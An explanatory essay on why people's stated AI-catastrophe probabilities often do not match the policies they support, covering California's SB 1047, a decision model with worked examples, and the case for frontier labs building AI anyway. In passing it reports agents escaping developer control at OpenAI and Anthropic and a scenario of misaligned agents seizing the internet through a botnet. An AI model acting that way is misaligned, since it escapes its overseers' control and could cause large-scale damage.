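# Mismatches between stated AI risk estimates and advocated policy

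## What is being compared: risk estimates, policies and SB 1047

People's views on what governments should do about artificial intelligence (AI) are not always what an outsider would expect from their views on how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which builds some of the world's most capable AI models, and he puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In his 2023 essay *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that he was not all that worried about extinction any time soon, but he still argued for taking precautions without delay.

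A *risk estimate* is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. People in the field call it p(doom), half as a joke, and at one workshop Marcus attended, the icebreaker was to give your name and your p(doom). Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland whom Marcus quotes, thinks policy people care about p(doom) because those with a higher figure will accept larger trade-offs to lower it. On this reasoning, people with higher estimates should favor stricter rules. A *mismatch* is a pairing of estimate and policy that doesn't fit this pattern. A mismatch isn't necessarily inconsistent, since the person may hold another belief that makes the pairing sensible. For example, Englander noted that someone with a very low p(doom) might want to regulate AI for other reasons.

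### What a stated estimate leaves open

Risk estimates refer to different events, even when they come from one person. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces a set of estimates published by Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined that company's board in September 2026. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, meaning a world that AI systems govern. He put the chance that most humans die at 20%, made up of 11% because of a takeover and 9% for other reasons around the arrival of powerful AI, such as a more destructive war. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in some way, which combines the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without one, and 15% for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia. Any of these figures could be cited as "Christiano's p(doom)", and the highest is more than four times the lowest.

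Comparisons between people are even less reliable. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, as Axios reported. These figures don't show which man is more worried, because Amodei's phrase could include outcomes well short of extinction. Low estimates are also hard to compare, because someone who answers "under 1%" may be thinking only of an AI system going rogue. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argued that many people find it implausible that a superintelligent system would go rogue and so wrongly dismiss existential risk. He sees the basic danger as the power such systems would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies.

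The estimates also cover different time spans. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, while Marcus takes p(doom) to mean extinction in, say, the next hundred. Christiano's 20% also covers ten years, but they start when AI becomes powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. A reader who expects that to happen in 2090 could accept Christiano's number and still put the risk over Hubinger's ten years close to zero.

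The speaker's assumptions about policy are the least visible. Englander speaks of a "default" p(doom), which suggests the risk if nobody makes a special effort to reduce it. Others include in their estimates the effort they expect. Katja Grace, a researcher whom Marcus quotes with approval, arrived at 19% after a long calculation and warned her audience that she might change it the next day. She added that many of the inputs would change if people did different things, for instance if they worked harder to find out what goes on inside AI systems.

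Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, used this last point to object to the whole idea. He believes that the risk is real and serious, but when asked for his own probability of doom, he called the concept "badly misleading". He argued that humanity can make choices that render disaster almost inevitable within decades, and others that render it extremely unlikely, so a single figure hides the most important information, which is how much the risk depends on those choices. He grew frustrated with hearing people at AI companies quote their p(doom) fatalistically, as though their own decisions did not affect it. He thought the term was mainly useful as marketing, because when a respected person forcefully states a high or low number, others stop to ask why.

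Two people can report the same p(doom) but differ on whether regulation would reduce the risk. Suppose both answer 10%. The first thinks the risk is 30% if governments do nothing and 5% under strict rules, and puts the chance of strict rules at 80%, which gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. The second thinks the risk is 10% whatever governments do. Preventing catastrophe is a strong reason for the first person to campaign for the rules, but not a reason for the second.

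Nielsen's argument establishes that a single risk estimate is not enough to answer a question about policy. A speaker would have to give at least two, the risk with the policy and the risk without it, and hardly anyone quoted in the press has done so. It would go too far to conclude that nobody should put a number on an event that depends on human choices, since people also give odds on who will win a war or whether an epidemic will overwhelm hospitals.

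### What counts as a policy

The policy half of the comparison is just as loose. People describe someone as "for" or "against" AI regulation based on at least four kinds of behaviour, which can easily combine in unexpected ways.

A company can build frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and also ask the government to regulate it, so building them doesn't show what laws it wants. Supporting regulation in general commits a person to very little, whereas backing a named bill means accepting its thresholds, its penalties and the office that enforces it. Supporting a pause or a ban is different from either. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. A supporter of that ban might find an ordinary safety bill too weak to support, while someone who backs the bill might think a ban reckless or unenforceable.

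Marcus's position shows how a mismatch can disappear once somebody fills in these blanks. He rates doom as unlikely but wants action on AI, which the simple rule would not predict. However, he distinguishes p(doom) from what he calls p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills perhaps 1% of the population (about 80 million people) or more, and he thinks that second probability is "a lot higher". He can easily imagine such an incident. In one of his scenarios, bad actors who have bet against the stock market use AI to shut down the American power grid, the United States wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict escalates into a war. He asks for precautions, but rejects bombing data centres because he thinks the probabilities are neither high nor imminent enough to warrant it. So he wants moderate measures against a risk he considers substantial, as the rule predicts, and the mismatch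 appears only when his policy views are compared with his p(doom). The fit is rough because he attaches no figure to p(catastrophe).

### What SB 1047 would have required

The best-documented dispute in which such pairings emerged was over a 2024 California bill, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* described it as "light touch". AI companies and researchers were divided over the bill. The State Assembly passed the final text on 28 August, and the Senate passed it on 29 August.

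California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) would also have counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the two computing thresholds every year. The dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute and risen only with inflation, so a model that cost less to train would have remained outside the law however capable it was.

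The harm that the bill aimed to prevent was well short of extinction. A "critical harm" meant one of these, if a covered model caused it or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
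- other grave harms of comparable severity.

SB 1047 did not count harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill's definition of harm matters for every comparison with someone's p(doom). A person who puts extinction at one in a thousand might consider a $500 million cyberattack quite likely, and the probability of the cyberattack is the one relevant to the bill.

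Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse and build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. This duty did not cover copies controlled by others, such as those of a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for the risk of critical harm and the conditions under which it would shut a model down, in enough detail for a third party to check whether it had followed the protocol. It would publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state's Attorney General on request. The developer would choose the tests itself, but it had to do so with reasonable care, keep records good enough for others to repeat the tests, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable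 risk of critical harm.

Under SB 1047, an independent auditor would have examined each developer every year from 2026, and a senior officer of the company would have signed an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to verify the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill would also have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks from retaliation if they took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. This protection would have applied even if the model was too small to be covered by the rest of the bill or the employer had broken no law.

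SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue over violations. The main penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model just over the threshold, those limits were about $10 million and $30 million. The penalty would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A court could also have awarded damages or issued an injunction. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered, among other things, how the developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

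### The amendments of August 2024

Several of those provisions were only two weeks old when the legislature voted. Wiener amended the bill on 15 August, and the three central changes removed a perjury penalty, set a new legal standard for developers and dropped a planned regulator. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes each change. Calvin was counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, so he had an interest in presenting it as moderate, but the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported the same three central changes.

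| Subject | Before 15 August | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | Possible without harm or imminent risk | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk |
| False statements to the state | Penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, under a Board of Frontier Models |
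| Size of the board | Five members | Nine members |
| Fine-tuning | No permanent cost threshold | No developer duties below $10 million, and no agency can change this |

The change to penalties limited what lawyers call pre-harm enforcement, which is legal action against a developer for inadequate precautions before any damage has occurred. After August, the state could no longer fine a company merely for a poor protocol. It could still act before a disaster if the danger was imminent, or seek an injunction, which, as Calvin pointed out, requires a threat of irreparable injury under California law. The new legal standard was the ordinary one in accident law, which required a developer to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in its place. The final text also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that an earlier California State Assembly committee analysis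 had described as the body that would oversee the whole process. Objections made in July to the new regulator therefore don't apply to the final text, so statements about SB 1047 should be dated.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He gave no probability of catastrophe in his veto message, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, and he thought a state might well have to act alone if Congress did not act.

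Newsom objected to the bill's design. He wrote that because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a false sense of security, when smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous. The bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, and he worried about curtailing innovation in California, which by his count was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

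Newsom was right that the bill left out small models, since its $100 million floor would have excluded them permanently. His complaint about basic functions is weaker, because the bill's duties applied to a model as a whole and put no extra burden on simple uses once a developer had met them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, did not believe that Newsom had vetoed it for being too narrow. He argued in his newsletter, thezvi, that a broader bill would have been more likely to meet a veto, and he suspected that the motive was concern for industry, lobbying or presidential ambition. His argument is reasonable, because Newsom had earlier warned of the bill's "chilling effect", but it remains an inference about motive. Publicly, Newsom supported regulation in general but rejected this bill, and he announced at the same time that he would work with the Stanford computer scientist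 Fei-Fei Li and other academics on different guardrails.

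## Why a probability alone does not settle a policy

The case for a safety law depends on its *marginal effect*, meaning how much it changes the probability of catastrophe. That effect can be tiny even when the probability is large. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026), draws this distinction. A "Pascal's mugging" is a case where someone gives up something of real value for a minute chance of an enormous gain. Some defenders of AI safety work had argued that it can't be a Pascal's mugging because p(doom) is high. Thornley's counterexample is a coin that God will flip at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you would be foolish to accept, because the stranger is almost certainly lying.

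Thornley thinks people working on AI safety have a large enough chance of making a difference. A commenter replied that small chances of averting doom come with small chances of causing it, and that many people in the field already believe some respected interventions do harm, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that both chances count. Both also count for a law, which may work or may backfire.

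### The decision model

Suppose a person judges a proposed rule by its expected consequences. She supports it if:

(fall in probability of catastrophe × value at stake) + other benefits > cost

The other benefits might include less fraud or fewer small cyberattacks. The cost covers everything people give up because of the rule, from staff time to useful products that arrive late. The fall in probability is:

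p × [q·r − (1 − q)·b]

- p is the risk of catastrophe without the rule.
- q is the chance that the government applies the rule well.
- r is the share of the risk that the rule then removes.
- b is the share that the rule adds if officials botch it, or if an organised interest gains control of the regulator (*regulatory capture*).

Inside the brackets, q·r is the share of the risk that the rule is expected to remove, and (1 − q)·b is the share it is expected to add. Multiplying the difference by p converts it to percentage points of probability. Every term except p stands for a *mediating belief*, which is a belief, other than the risk estimate, that determines which policy follows from that estimate.

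Rules aimed at the same danger can have very different values of r. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled three companies racing through the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. He started from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research lowered the risk in his model to 53.6%, while a common limit on the share spent on making AI more capable lowered it to 4.1%. This makes r about 29% for the first rule and 95% for the second. Gan calls his numbers a scenario, not estimates, and both results leave out q because they assume that the rule binds every company.

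### Two people and one rule

Consider two invented people, A and B, who are deciding whether to support the same bill.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the rule (p) | 25% | 1% |
| Chance the government applies it well (q) | 20% | 70% |
| Share of risk removed if so (r) | 5% | 20% |
| Share of risk added if not (b) | 2% | 2% |
| Expected share removed, q·r | 1% | 14% |
| Expected share added, (1 − q)·b | 1.6% | 0.6% |
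| Change in risk, in percentage points | +0.15 | −0.13 |

Suppose A thinks catastrophe is 25 times as likely as B does, but A opposes a bill that B supports. Both positions are consistent. A thinks the government has an 80% chance of getting the bill's rule wrong, and expects little benefit even if it gets the rule right. B thinks the government is more likely to get the rule right, and that the right rule would help more.

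Governments routinely spend money on smaller changes in risk than these. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* values a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a global catastrophe this decade, counting only American lives. It defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, which gives each American at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in it. The cut would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. If A and B have the same kind of catastrophe in mind, B's 0.13 points are worth about $870 billion after discounting, and A expects the rule to do about $970 billion of damage, not counting compliance costs.

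### Which belief flips each verdict

In the next table, each person adopts one of the other's beliefs at a time and keeps the rest of their own. The table omits b because they agree on it.

| Belief taken from the other person | A's new result | B's new result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the rule (p) | +0.006 points | −3.35 points |
| Chance of good application (q) | −0.73 points | −0.024 points |
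| Share of risk removed (r) | −0.60 points | −0.029 points |

If A adopted B's low risk estimate, A would still expect the rule to make things slightly worse. If A's estimate rose to 50%, A would oppose the rule twice as strongly, because the harm A expects from a botched rule grows with the risk. A higher p strengthens support only when the expression in brackets is positive, so "higher risk, stricter rules" holds only if the rules do more good than harm.

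Modest changes in the other terms would make A switch sides. Leaving costs aside, A would support the rule if q rose above 29%, r rose above 8% or b fell below 1.25%. B's position is much harder to change. B would think the rule increases the risk only if q fell below 9%, r fell below 0.9% or b rose above 47%. Smaller changes could be enough to make B oppose the rule once costs are included. If B shared A's view of government, B would value the rule at only about $155 billion, and so would oppose it if it cost $200 billion.

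The best amount to spend on AI safety depends on how effective the spending is as well as how large the risk is. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) derived the best ratio of safety spending to consumption by multiplying the effectiveness of the spending, the size of the risk, and the value people place on their remaining lives. His rough lower bounds are 0.01 for effectiveness (1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01%), 1% for the risk, and 180 years of consumption for the value of remaining life, which give a ratio of 1.8%. In his full model, which makes more favourable assumptions about effectiveness, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. It drops to zero if the risk is a tenth as large or if the spending is a fifth as effective. Jones ran the model 10 million times with different combinations of assumptions,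 and in a third of the runs the best choice was to spend nothing.

Jones assumes that more spending never increases the risk, which amounts to setting b to zero. That is reasonable for research grants, but for a law it leaves out A's main objection. If b were zero, A would support the rule as long as it was cheap enough.

### Four grounds for opposing a safety bill

People who oppose a bill like SB 1047 usually do so for one or more of four reasons. They may think that the risk is too small. The other three reasons do not concern how likely the harm is: they may think that developers should not bear liability, that a better alternative exists, or that the bill would fail or backfire.

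Whether a risk is too small to justify a policy depends partly on what it would take to reduce that risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues for an international duty to regulate AI, quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis as seeing "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks". He argues that regulation would impede progress that brings extraordinary benefits. Someone with the same probability estimate who expected smaller benefits, or thought regulation would barely delay them, could reach the opposite conclusion.

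An objection to liability can enter the model as a downside. For example, an opponent might expect the threat of lawsuits to stop developers from releasing useful AI models. But some people object on principle. They hold that if a criminal uses an AI model to attack a power grid, the criminal is responsible and the developer isn't. They consider liability unjust however much it would reduce the risk, so no change in p, q or r would persuade them.

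People who prefer an alternative are comparing the bill with that alternative, not with doing nothing, so the formula has to be applied to each option. Suppose B believes that a federal law would cut the risk by 0.3 points, but that Congress will pass it only if California's bill fails. At a 30% chance of passage, the federal law is worth 0.09 points on average, less than the 0.13 points from the state bill. At 60% it is worth 0.18 points, and B should oppose the state bill. The two options are equally good at about 45%. If the state bill wouldn't affect what Congress does, B doesn't need to choose between them, and preferring federal rules is not a reason to oppose the state bill.

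The last ground combines two claims, that a bill would fail and that it would backfire. Failure means that q or r is low and, at worst, the effort is wasted, while backfiring requires b to be above zero. Governor Newsom made both claims about SB 1047 in his veto message. He wrote that the bill would miss dangerous small models, which lowers r, and that it could give the public a false sense of security, which raises b.

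The distinction matters because someone can think a bill is weak and still want it to pass. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by a writer who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. The writer expects light rules to do little directly about AI systems with the wrong goals, but welcomes them because mandatory safety tests and whistleblower protection could reveal alarming behaviour and make governments more willing to impose strict rules. The writer also considers that light rules might backfire if politicians felt they had already dealt with the problem, or if campaigners spent time on weak bills that they could have spent on strong ones. The writer found mixed evidence on whether small measures lead to larger ones, including a 1983 meta-analysis of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that people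 who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a bigger one. Much of r and b for a light rule may therefore depend on its influence on later laws, which is harder to predict than its direct effect.

### Decision thresholds

A *decision threshold* is the probability at which the better choice changes. Doctors use the idea when they treat patients without a firm diagnosis. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a patient with a sore throat who may have a streptococcal infection. At some probability of infection, the doctor is indifferent between giving antibiotics and withholding them. She should treat the patient only if the probability is higher than that.

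*The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's original model, which compares the expected outcomes of treating and not treating a patient. The two are equal when the probability of disease is H ÷ (H + B), where B is the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease and H is the harm to a patient who doesn't. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10%, so she should prescribe the same treatment whether her estimate is 20% or 90%.

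For an AI rule, rearranging the decision model gives the threshold as:

(cost − other benefits) ÷ (value at stake × [q·r − (1 − q)·b])

Suppose the bill costs $100 billion and has no other benefits. Under Shulman and Thornley's valuation and B's other beliefs, the bill is worth its cost if the risk is above about 0.12%. B could lower the estimate from 1% to 0.2%, or raise it to 30%, and still support the bill. For A, the expression in brackets is negative, so A should oppose the bill at every level of risk unless the bill has large enough benefits of other kinds.

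Aryeh Englander recommends finding the probabilities at which a decision would change before estimating the risk. In a comment under Marcus's essay, he gave the example of someone who would make the same decision at any p(doom) between 0.1 and 0.9. If all the plausible estimates fall in that range, refining them is pointless. By this standard, much of the argument over whether the risk is 5% or 20% may be irrelevant to a particular bill.

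Different policies have different risk thresholds, and a cheap policy can have a very low one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that rules about process often have no substantial downside. One of its examples is a duty to register a model with the government once its development passes a set cost or amount of computing. It accepts that rules against deploying certain models would need a careful cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a registration rule costs $100 million, has a 70% chance of working, removes 1% of the risk if it works, and does no harm if it doesn't. On the same valuation, a person should support it at any risk above about 0.002%, or one in 45,000. A person who thinks the risk is too small to justify the cost of a ban may still have good reason to support registration.

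The level of risk people will accept also depends on their values. Economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculated that a planner weighing AI's benefits against extinction should accept a one-off risk only below 0.28%. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, wanted developers to go slowly until the risk was negligible, for instance under 0.001% per century. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% would go ahead under the first standard but go slowly under the second.

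### Where the model breaks down

Not everyone weighs expected costs against expected benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* reports that where catastrophic damage is possible, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks only that regulators achieve their aim by the least costly means, and does not call for a cost-benefit analysis. Someone who follows this approach first decides that the danger deserves a response and then looks for the cheapest one that works.

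The newsletter *AI Snake Oil* starts from limits on state power, arguing that governments shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, replied that this principle, taken seriously, would rule out a huge number of existing laws. This reply is strong against an absolute rule, but weaker against a milder one that requires better evidence for more severe restrictions. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* accepts that no agreed set of principles settles policy in every case. It also acknowledges an obvious criticism of its own arguments, that they consider the downside of a catastrophe risk but not the benefits of taking it.

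The terms are also less independent than the formula suggests. Someone who thinks superintelligent AI will be extremely hard to control has reason to assign a high p, but also a low r for ordinary safety testing, since testing would not solve the problem. There can be a trade-off between q and r as well. The AI Futures Project thinks the best rule, if the government implements it well, is a limit on the risk each company may create, as estimated by outside experts. In its example, the limit cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%, so r is about 47%. But because the estimates are subjective, this rule is more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government than a limit on computing power, which would apply equally to all the leading companies. If the risk limit had only a 30% chance of working, it would remove about 14% of the risk on average. A simpler rule that removed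 20% of the risk and had a 70% chance of working would do as well.

The formula also treats the harm from a botched rule as a share of the existing risk. A 2% increase raises A's estimate from 25% to 25.5%, or half a percentage point, but raises B's by only 0.02 points. This makes sense if a bad rule hampers safety work, because the damage then depends on how much danger there already was. It makes less sense if the fear is that a government will use its new powers over AI to build a dictatorship, which could happen even if the technology were fairly safe. If a botched rule added half a point for B too, the expected harm would be 0.15 points against an expected gain of 0.14, and B would narrowly oppose the bill.

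Timing also matters, but the model treats the decision as a single choice made today. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, a later bill on frontier models, quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk. Someone who expects to learn a lot in the next two years might reasonably wait, provided a law passed then would still come in time.

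The most awkward problem is that the model has enough adjustable terms to justify almost any position. Given A's other beliefs and a rule that costs very little, a q of 25% leads to opposition and a q of 30% to support. Frontier AI regulators have almost no track record that could show which figure is more accurate. Someone who had already chosen a position, out of loyalty or for money, could pick the figure that supports it and present a calculation with no mistakes.

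## Building frontier models while rating the risk high

Outsiders are most puzzled by people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe while building it themselves. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes Grok. All three have called the danger serious, and their companies compete to build the most capable systems.

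### What the builders have said about the risk

Amodei gave his figure of 25% for things going "really, really badly" in September 2025. His most recent long essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), contains no number. In it, he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and that the right choices can make it very small. Nielsen's objection to p(doom) was similar.

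In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, several hundred times the $500 million that SB 1047 treated as a critical harm.

Altman has declined to give a number. When Fortune asked him in September 2026 about a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade, he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to CNA's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk 'unacceptable'* (2026). He said companies must avoid taking that kind of risk, "whether it's 10 or eight or six", and that he believed they could. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports his claim that OpenAI has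 never taken a 10% risk of destroying humanity and never would. He also told Fortune that no company had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act on the values people want them to have.

These answers are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can estimate the risk, Altman can't know that OpenAI has stayed below 10%. He may have meant only that the models OpenAI has built so far are too weak to kill everyone, since he said the same of Astra, its flagship. That much narrower claim would leave open how dangerous the next few models will be.

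Musk has given figures more readily. In March 2024 he said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%, and in February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was a 20% chance of annihilation. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Musk gave no figure and replied only that Amodei was right, according to OKDiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026).

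### The argument for building anyway

The usual defence of the builders concerns their *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happens if they build AI and what would have happened otherwise. It has four steps:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. A careful developer at the frontier can do safety research on the best models, set norms that its rivals copy, and tell lawmakers what the technology can do.
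3. The good this does is greater than the harm the company causes by speeding up the field.
4. The total risk is therefore lower with the company than without it.

Amodei writes that Anthropic was founded on the belief that it could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it didn't exist. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and then uses competition for staff and customers to push other companies into adopting them. He doesn't mean a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

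The argument doesn't require a low risk estimate. Suppose that without a certain lab the chance of catastrophe would be 25%. The lab removes 2 percentage points through safer conduct and adds 1 by accelerating its rivals, so the risk falls to 24%. If it adds 3 points instead, the risk rises to 26%. The starting figure makes no difference to whether the lab helps or harms:

| Risk without the lab | Lab removes 2 points, adds 1 | Lab removes 2 points, adds 3 |
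|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 61% |
| 25% | 24% | 26% |
| 5% | 4% | 6% |

A person can believe that AI will probably kill everyone and still think it right to run an AI company, if they think the company makes that outcome slightly less likely. Amodei's 25% estimate is no evidence for or against Anthropic, because it is the risk in a world where Anthropic exists. Judging Anthropic's effect would require comparing that with the risk if the company didn't exist. Nobody can observe that alternative, and Amodei doesn't estimate the difference in either of his 2026 essays on pacing.

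The starting risk estimate matters for other questions, such as whether every company should stop and how much danger to accept for the benefits.

### Would powerful AI arrive without them?

The argument that someone else will build frontier AI anyway is convincing for a single company. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers would continue. Amodei uses this argument when he writes that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

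The claim that "it will happen anyway" is much weaker when applied to all the companies together. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulations shape what is profitable for companies to build. He agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the danger worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Someone who accepts Karpf's point can still think one company's withdrawal would achieve little, but can't accept "it will happen anyway" as a company's reason to oppose laws that would bind everyone.

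The argument that others will build frontier models anyway also leaves out when they would do so. Others reaching the same capabilities five years later is very different from their doing so five weeks later. If a company's participation brings the dangerous stage forward, that counts against participating, even if the stage was bound to come.

### What a careful developer can change

Amodei's main evidence for the Race to the Top comes from recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason, and reports that after a few do so, those companies almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought this "a cool dynamic" but noted that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic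 have a reason to praise its safety practices whatever their real motive, so rivals may get a false idea of what attracts staff.

A better-documented case is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them without waiting for anyone else. Altman then wrote that OpenAI would accept independent evaluators too, and the voluntary accord the leading companies signed at the White House on 29 September advocated similar steps. This is the sequence the Race to the Top predicts. It is less clear how much Anthropic's example contributed, because OpenAI had just lost control of its agents and had its own reasons to seek outside scrutiny.

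Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that the "top" is too low. If even the most careful company's precautions would fail against a superintelligent system, persuading others to copy them removes little of the risk. He thinks the strategy makes sense only if Amodei believes that competent engineering and moderate caution are enough. Amodei does believe this, and he points out that AI systems could be among the best defences against carelessly built AI, but his essay mostly asserts the belief rather than arguing for it. Amodei also reported that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic, so even a company that markets itself as cautious can lose control of its models.

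The strategy also doesn't clearly require a company to lead. Amodei concedes in a footnote that it still works from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz took this as a reason for Anthropic to settle for second place, or a shared first, where it would accelerate the field less. Amodei's answer is that a leader can do more to pull the others upward. They disagree about how large these effects are, and neither offers measurements.

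### How much a new company speeds up the others

Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Critics argue that each company founded to make AI safer gives the others a new reason to hurry.

The history partly supports the argument that someone else will build the technology anyway. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two men founded OpenAI with others later that year, and the email became public through Musk's lawsuit against it. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training more powerful models. When he launched xAI that July, he said that he would press pause if he could, but that it didn't seem realistic. Google had a strong lead in 2015.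 By 2023 three more companies were competing with it, each with a founder who thought the technology dangerous, and the argument had become truer partly because of these companies.

This doesn't show how much faster AI arrived, because the same researchers and investors might have gathered in other companies, and Google might have moved just as fast without them. Anthropic also held back at times. For example, it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for research until after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

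Amodei, who recently argued for slowing down, believes that an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous, if spent on alignment, could "greatly reduce" the risk. If so, losing a year could greatly increase it. Suppose two extra years would cut the risk from 25% to 15%, or five percentage points a year. A lab whose presence brings the critical stage forward by six months would then add 2.5 points. That is more than the 2 points the lab in the table removes through safer conduct, so that lab would be doing net harm.

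His partial answer is that time was once much less useful. He argues that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody would have known what to do with it. The models of that period were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a company that sped up progress before 2023 made both the models worth studying and the dangerous models arrive sooner, but left about as much time between them as before.

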